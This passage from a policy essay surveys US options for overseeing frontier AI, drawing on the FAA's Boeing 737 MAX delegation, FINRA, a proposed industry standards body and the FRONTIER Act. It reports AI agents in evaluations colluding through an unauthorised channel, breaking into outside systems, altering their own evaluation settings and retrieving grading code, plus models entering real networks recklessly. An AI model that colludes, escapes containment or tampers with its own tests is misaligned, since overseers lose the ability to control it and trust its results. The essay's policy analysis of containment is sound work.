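No law establishes CAISI, so a president or commerce secretary could close it or change its purpose. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The British institute's budget of £66 million is eight or nine times as large. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

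The June order gave the NSA the final decision on which models to cover and required officials only to consult CAISI's parent agency. That makes some sense for hacking, which the NSA understands well, but less for loss of control, because an intelligence agency has no obvious advantage in judging whether an AI system will obey its developer.

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion in June on a lack of preparation. He said officials had been dismissive of the risks and had not hired the experts they needed, so approval depended on an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS). More money for CAISI would address part of this complaint, but its experts would have no say in the decision unless someone was required to listen to them.

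### Licensing without a law

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. OpenAI agreed to the GPT-5.6 preview voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner made the case again on the website Lawfare in October, when the framework was still secret.

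Critics on the right had already reached much the same conclusion. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the official aim as keeping America's lead in AI while dealing with threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure. The June order disclaims licensing, and the outgoing AI adviser ruled it out in July. Officials imposed the export controls under a separate law, before the framework existed. There is no public evidence that the government has punished a developer for refusing to take part.

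This defence is correct about the framework's wording. But the June letter did require a licence, even if officials called the requirement an export control. The letter also makes later requests hard to refuse, because a developer asked to delay a model has to consider that the same government shut down a competitor's product in one evening. Conner's description is therefore accurate for Fable and Mythos, and a reasonable inference for GPT-5.6.

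Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Presidents would have to disclose each use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it.

### What the June letter showed

Supporters of a dedicated authority can take some encouragement from how quickly the government acted. Scherer feared that federal rules would arrive after a product had already done its harm, but the Commerce Department withdrew Fable three days after its release. It could do this because the public could use Fable only through services that Anthropic could switch off. If Anthropic had published the weights, the department could not have recalled them.

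Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that many AI safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long asked for something like this power, but had hoped the government would use it with better judgement. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Officials allowed the launch, reversed their decision because of a single report, and relented once Anthropic had fixed a weakness that gave users little they couldn't get from other models.

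That looks overcautious, but officials without criteria can just as easily let a dangerous model through. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous and officials stop 20% of them, based on whatever reports reach them. If those reports are unrelated to the actual danger, 5% of the models they let through will still be dangerous. The mediocre reviewer in the chapter on drug approval would cut this to 1.2% while stopping fewer models.

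Opponents of an authority can point out that an existing department stopped a release without one. They can also cite the episode as a warning. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever somebody reports a flaw. A developer in Anthropic's position has little recourse, because the 2018 law exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agencies. The developer could still bring a constitutional challenge, but that could take longer than the model's useful life.

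Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. The government had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans, according to the digital rights group EFF. A court blocked those sanctions. In June, Anthropic got ninety minutes' notice, while OpenAI had time to negotiate a preview. This could be because Anthropic had already released its model and OpenAI had not, but outsiders can't tell without published reasons.

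Conner imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. The same power could do more damage with more capable AI, because if officials could secretly choose who gets the most powerful systems first, they could help one group gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Ngo raised this danger about strict regulation, and the administration created a version of it without a regulator.

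Some organisations that usually disagree about regulation drew a similar lesson. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally wants less regulation, said the episode strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework. An article in War on the Rocks proposed an AI security review agency established by law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Evidently, the government will now step in when a model alarms officials, whether or not Congress creates a regulator.

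### The attack on Hugging Face

All of these measures mainly cover releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, while officials were still writing the framework. The evaluation organisation METR published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

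On 19 July, five agents also built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. This is especially worrying for a regulator that relies on test results, because a model that can alter its own test can make the result meaningless.

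The risk of an escape also rises with the number of agents. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. A test of ten agents would have a 1% chance of at least one escape, but a test of 1,200 would have a 70% chance. If the agents can communicate, the first to escape can show the others how. A company could therefore run many small tests without trouble and have a serious accident the first time it ran a large one.

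Other developers have had similar accidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

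These incidents involved AI systems acting outside their developers' control, though none came close to an existential catastrophe. The harm came before any release, so officials could not have prevented the attacks by refusing to let the public use the models. The June order tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers, but computer-crime laws generally require intent, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this attack.

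### Covering internal deployment

A rule that applies only at release could make internal risks worse. If officials might delay a finished model for a month, its developer has a reason to use it internally during the delay, perhaps to help build its successor. The August framework reportedly restricts employees' access during the review, which would be an important step. But participation is voluntary, and the review comes shortly before release, when the developer may already have tested and used the model for months.

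An authority would therefore need some power over what developers do with models before offering them to anyone. Approving every internal test would be impractical, because a developer may run thousands, and it would slow the research that finds dangerous behaviour. The authority could instead approve a company's testing facilities and procedures, much as the government already inspects laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It could require real isolation from the internet, independent monitoring of large groups of agents, and a report within hours if any agent escaped. Inspectors could check whether the isolation worked without first deciding whether a model was safe.

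This would be easier to enforce than a judgement about extinction risk, because a broken barrier is easier to recognise than a dangerous intention. It would also have addressed the known cause of Anthropic's accidents, a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. It would protect less against a model that could find unknown flaws in the barrier, as OpenAI's models did, so inspectors would have to assume that some barriers will fail and require developers to use several.

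Some members of Congress have drawn the same conclusion about containment. In August 2026, Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to a pending bill (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

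## Oversight run or funded by the industry

Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do. One remedy is for the industry to do much of the checking itself, with or without government supervision. American aircraft makers have certified parts of their own planes for decades, and stockbrokers have had their own regulator since 1939. Three leading AI companies now want a similar body for themselves.

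### Boeing employees as government inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency can't check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The FAA eventually handed over 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in March 2017. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

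The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but the software used only one at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight made the software force the nose down again and again until the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 much the same happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

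A House committee, the Transportation Department's inspector general and a panel of aviation regulators from several countries investigated how the FAA had approved this software. They found that the agency had known little about it.

- Boeing first limited each activation to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't.
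- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four. At least four employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency.
- Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training, so it had a reason to make the software seem unimportant. The FAA let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual.
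- In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Delegation helps explain why the FAA missed the danger, but not what the agency did after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or about one every three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after China and many other countries had done so.

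Weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to delegate more. In December 2020, it kept the delegation system but added controls. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. Manufacturers must tell the agency about software that can move the flight controls. The FAA also has to check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the review of a critical new feature.

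### Safer flying under the same agency

The MAX is an exception to a strong safety record. *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is about a 39-fold drop, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. No major American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees throughout this period.

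Delegated oversight can therefore coexist with a high level of safety, at least where investigators can learn from a crash what went wrong. They recover the flight recorders, regulators order changes, and airlines avoid a plane that passengers distrust. All of this happened with the MAX, but only after 346 people had died. If an AI developer hid an equally bad test result about a model capable of causing extinction, there might be no one left to investigate.

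The FAA also had a practical reason to delegate work. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI authority wouldn't have that reason, because it would oversee only a few frontier developers and could manage with far fewer people.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs and funds to set and enforce rules for its members. It writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, registers their staff and punishes offenders. FINRA is a private non-profit, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

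FINRA's members pay fees based on their revenue, trading and number of employees. A regulator could be tempted to fine firms for the money, so FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it can spend them (FINRA, 2026).

When FINRA's staff accuse a firm of breaking the rules, a panel hears the case. The panel usually has one professional hearing officer and two members from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees financial markets, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and has to approve most of its rules.

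Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, which has 16 to 25 seats. The public majority was a response to the SEC's findings in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to enforce some of its own rules and that Nasdaq traders had too much influence over it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let the industry have the majority again. Under the proposal, the smallest board allowed would have seven industry seats, five public seats and one seat for the chief executive.

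FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq, and that the change would bring more expertise to the board. Brokers already have considerable influence there. InvestmentNews' *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* covers the re-election of the chair, an executive at the brokerage Raymond James. Whatever its merits, FINRA's request shows that a safeguard written after a scandal can come up for removal thirty years later. An AI body would need rules that its members couldn't easily relax once the public lost interest.

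### FINRA's record

FINRA does punish its members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty so far and roughly 7% of the company's revenue the year before. FINRA also bars individual brokers from the industry every year.

However, many offenders stay in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found, in records from 2005 to 2015, that about 7% of American financial advisers had been disciplined or had paid to settle a complaint. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

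FINRA has also missed some large frauds. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received credible warnings from several sources about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. But the SEC also missed both frauds for years despite repeated warnings, so these cases are poor evidence that a government agency would have done better.

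Nobody has been able to compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so its overall effect is uncertain. It seems reasonably good at routine inspections but less good at catching rare disasters, which matters more for existential risk. Enforcement may also soon become gentler. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* says recent outside recommendations could give firms more chances to defend themselves and make it easier to earn credit for cooperating.

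### From Hassabis's proposal to a private body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. He proposed a standards body like FINRA that would work in stages under federal oversight and that the industry would mostly fund.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates it regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone can download it.
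2. Developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

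The tests would change perhaps every three months. Developers would help write them at first, but the body would later write its own secret tests. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The Trump administration was already working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It was unclear how the SEC, whose expertise is in financial markets, would oversee AI companies, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had not sold shares to the public. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, as The Information's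 *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

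李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the planned organisation would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and decide how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. Its founders hadn't agreed on whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR. The founders had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

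| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | compulsory for most brokers | voluntary, then tests required for US release | undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC | federal government | none |
| Board | public majority, for now | independent majority | not announced |
| Strongest penalty | expulsion from the business | keeping a model off the US market | not announced |

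The body Hassabis proposes could become part of a dedicated authority, as defined here, if Congress gave it legal powers. The companies' version could not be part of one because it would be private and unable to compel anyone.

### Speed, pay and expertise

Supporters make a good case for leaving at least the testing to a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the argument of Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas. He argues that the government has little AI expertise, that its procedures are too slow or too arbitrary, and that it isn't well suited to funding the large research effort that better tests would require.

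Pay is probably the strongest of these reasons. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. CAISI's entire budget of up to $10 million would pay for at most 25 people at that salary, with nothing left for computers. If three companies each contributed $100 million a year, a private body could hire 300 people at that salary and have $180 million left.

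The argument that a private body would act faster than a government one has weakened since July. The draft order stalled within weeks, and the companies had not launched their own organisation almost five months after Hassabis said it would take "months". A body under SEC supervision would also have to wait for approval of its rules. But a private body could still change a test much faster than a federal agency could change a regulation.

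Frazier himself warns that self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private organisation can't exercise that much government power unsupervised. For the same reason, a private AI body with the legal power to keep a model off the market would probably need a government agency to supervise it, and that agency would need its own experts to review decisions properly.

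### Whether the examiners would be independent

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies five unsolved problems with a FINRA for AI. The paper, co-written by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, argues that such a body could work but that whether anyone trusts it will depend on its design.

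They worry most about independence, and they compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence that payment corrupts inspections. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much payment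 mattered on its own. But an AI oversight body could adopt all of these changes, and industry money would do less damage if developers couldn't choose their examiners.

This would work less well for judgements about extinction risk. The regulator in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions again and find out who had lied, but no similar measurement can check an estimate that a model is unlikely to escape human control.

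Examiners might also be lenient because they want a job with a company they examine. Karpf argues that outside evaluators inside an AI company, as Amodei has proposed, would either earn much less than the company's staff and soon apply to join them, or earn as much and depend on the industry for their salaries. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally been tougher in their cases, probably because winning difficult cases impresses employers. An AI examiner might likewise build a reputation by finding a dangerous flaw, if the oversight body let examiners publish their findings.

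Under a Council on Foreign Relations proposal, only neutral money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define "safe", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, since a company gains more from influencing what counts as a pass than from influencing which computers are used.

### Secrets, allies, access and measurement

A body that tested every leading model before release would be a prime target for spies. Unlike FINRA's inspection reports, its reports might also describe a new way to attack a power grid or make a virus. Without any involvement from intelligence agencies, the body might miss dangers that a foreign government would discover first, but if the agencies controlled its reports too tightly, the public would lose its independent check.

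Frazier thinks other countries may accept an independent body more readily than one run by the US government alone. The Council on Foreign Relations authors expect allies to be reluctant to accept a body that American companies fund. Both could be right, because independence from Washington is of little use to Europeans if the body depends on Google and OpenAI. The Council authors also doubt that the public would trust testers who ignored jobs and privacy, so a narrow focus on extinction would make the body's work easier but could reduce its legitimacy.

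A more immediate problem is that outside testers see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can refuse access next time. Hassabis's review would also come just before release, so it would miss dangers that arise during internal deployment. The companies' planned rules for reporting accidents could cover some of these dangers. If the rules had existed in July, they might have required OpenAI to tell the other members promptly about the attack on Hugging Face.

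Even with full access, testers have no settled way to measure danger. New models soon score so highly on a benchmark that it can't distinguish between them, and a result may no longer apply after the developer changes the model. Existing government testers have the same problem. A well-funded body might make faster progress on it, which could be its most valuable contribution even if it never refused to approve a model.

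### Stopping a member's most valuable model

A private body without legal powers could threaten to expel a member, but the member could also leave. Suppose leaving would cost a developer $3 billion in lost customers and bad publicity, and its new model would earn $2 billion a month. The developer would leave rather than accept a delay of more than six weeks. If the model would earn $6 billion a month, it would wait only two weeks. The body would therefore have the least power over the most valuable models, which are also likely to be the most capable.

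The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of self-regulation that works. After the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor owners created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares the results in front of their chief executives. Owners take the institute seriously because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

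The institute could embarrass the owner, but a government agency had to close the plant. Like reactor owners, AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all. But a developer that stops its best model loses ground to competitors, whereas a reactor owner that repairs a plant loses little to plant owners in other states.

The other members might be too willing to delay a competitor's model. An agreement among rivals to hold back products could also break competition law. SEC supervision protects FINRA from many competition lawsuits, but the companies' plan has no government supervisor. The Straits Times (September 2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, quoted Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A coordinated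 slowdown, the most ambitious part of Hassabis's plan, would be especially open to this charge unless a law allowed it.

The government could have supplied the missing power under the second Trump administration's draft or in the later stages of Hassabis's plan. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues that it can't replace public oversight. The Boeing case supports this view and shows that the public overseer also has to be willing to act on what it learns.

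### Companies that don't join

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the new organisation's enforcement powers remain undefined. It would have no such powers over companies outside it. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a private American organisation cannot compel Moonshot to follow its rules.

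Another problem with voluntary membership is that the companies most likely to cut corners have the least reason to join, as with the safety promises that Han and colleagues modelled. Every delay that members accept also gives non-members time to catch up. Members could still make each other safer, which would matter a great deal if they stayed well ahead of everyone else.

Customers might put some pressure on developers outside the organisation. Banks, insurers and government departments could refuse to use a model that the organisation hadn't assessed, much as many buyers of electrical goods insist on a safety mark. But this wouldn't affect a developer that only used its model internally or gave it away.

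Stock exchanges could also apply pressure, because they set conditions for the companies they list. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed standards under which companies would have their AI risk policies independently examined every year and report publicly on the examination. The SEC could make such rules enforceable by approving them, but a company that disliked them could list its shares on another exchange.

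## The designs for a regulator before the US Congress

Only Congress could create a lasting federal power to stop AI developers that refuse to cooperate. Its members produced several designs in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The most detailed is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model even inside the company that built it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

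### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold California and New York use. It sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | any | any | publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
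| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish and follow a safety plan, hire a yearly auditor, report on internal use every three months |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | submit to continuous assessment by an auditor that the government has licensed |

A company counts as large only if it passes both financial tests, so one that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would escape most of the duties. This is a strange exemption for a law about catastrophes. Safe Superintelligence, for example, was founded to build superintelligence before selling anything else, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts its value at $32 billion.

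Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models appeared below 10²⁶ calculations, only Congress could bring them under the law.

### Incidents and auditors

A developer would have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department. The bill lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. Only one of these requires any harm, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, though New York's narrower definition might not have covered it.

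The licensed auditors would have access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems, including models it uses only internally. At least every six months, they would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The commerce department could revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had cleared proved unsafe.

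However, each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when auditors were misreporting their pollution. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The FRONTIER Act leaves conflicts of interest to rules that officials would write later.

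The auditors would also have to apply a very loose standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A 1% chance of this would be an expected loss of $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, and hardly any model could justify it. But if the auditor thought the chance was 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be only $44 billion, and a successful model's benefits might well exceed that. No existing test can establish which estimate is closer to the truth.

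Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A full year of fines for one violation would total $365 million, so a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would rather pay them than spend $20 billion on a precaution. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the more serious threat.

### How the government could block a model

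Developers could release a model without prior approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time.
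2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show the developer the evidence.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

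Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties would deter executives much more than the fines for paperwork violations.

This is a clear improvement on the letter that took Fable off the market in June. The secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and state what would end the suspension. But no court could review a provisional order before the final one unless the developer had a constitutional claim. Fable's suspension lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end before a judge looked at the evidence.

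The bill also makes these orders the only way any official, including the president, can restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary espionage.

The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster would have to be before the secretary could act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A secretary could argue that the risk is present as soon as a model can do such harm. A developer would reply that "imminent" has to mean soon. Courts would overturn an order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, so they would often accept the secretary's reading.

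All of this would need expert staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill on this point. The bill assigns most of the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the commerce secretary, but gives that official no office and no budget beyond registration fees. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before restricting a model but can ignore the advice.

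The continuous assessments of very large developers would also be delayed, becoming compulsory a year after the department licenses its first auditor able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first licence came that autumn, developers could wait until autumn 2028. The secretary could use the emergency power immediately, but for more than a year might have to do so without any report from a licensed auditor.

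### From the June draft to the November revision

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages, many of them about jobs, education and research. The draft would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, in law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that it would also have given the office $300 million over three years. The draft included no emergency power to stop a model.

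The sponsors introduced the July bill after the government withdrew Fable and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That version added the emergency orders, cut the time for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and made deception by a model a reportable incident.

The July bill also drops some useful parts of the June draft, including whistleblower protection and funding for CAISI. It omits the draft's provision treating any failure of a model's safeguards as an incident, which would arguably have covered Amazon's discovery that it could bypass Fable's safeguards.

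The biggest dispute was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that this would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, and that the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". A House Democratic group on AI opposed the draft within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

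In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising it. The July bill displaces state rules on only three subjects related to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. This was enough for Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

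The narrower preemption has two problems. It has no expiry date, whereas the June version would have ended after three years. It also covers every AI developer, including those too small to have duties under the federal law. A state therefore couldn't make a company report a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ calculations, and the federal government wouldn't either.

Even the bill's effect on existing state laws is uncertain. It bars states from enforcing rules that impose "new" obligations, which could mean obligations created after the bill passes or any that go beyond federal law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act might survive under the first reading but lose some of their force under the second.

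Supporters of preemption reasonably want developers to face one set of rules instead of fifty, and the July bill is stronger on paper than either state's law. But states have kept legislating while Congress has not. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. Illinois had just passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

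Suppose the state laws would lower existential risk slightly, and the federal law would lower it by three times as much if officials enforced it well but not at all if they didn't. Replacing the state laws with the federal law would reduce the risk further only if the chance of good enforcement was above one in three. Keeping both would be safer however well officials enforced the federal law. The July bill does provide some protection against weak federal enforcement, because state attorneys general could sue developers to enforce most of the federal rules.

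In November Trahan revised the plan again. The new version would leave state law in place, create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and allow corrective orders requiring a developer to fix a problem. The office would address the complaint that the July bill had nobody to run it. Corrective orders could be the more important change if officials may issue them before a danger is imminent, because the July bill gives officials few options between a modest fine and full emergency action.

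### The rival designs

| Design | Who would hold the power | Strongest power over a model |
|---|---|---|
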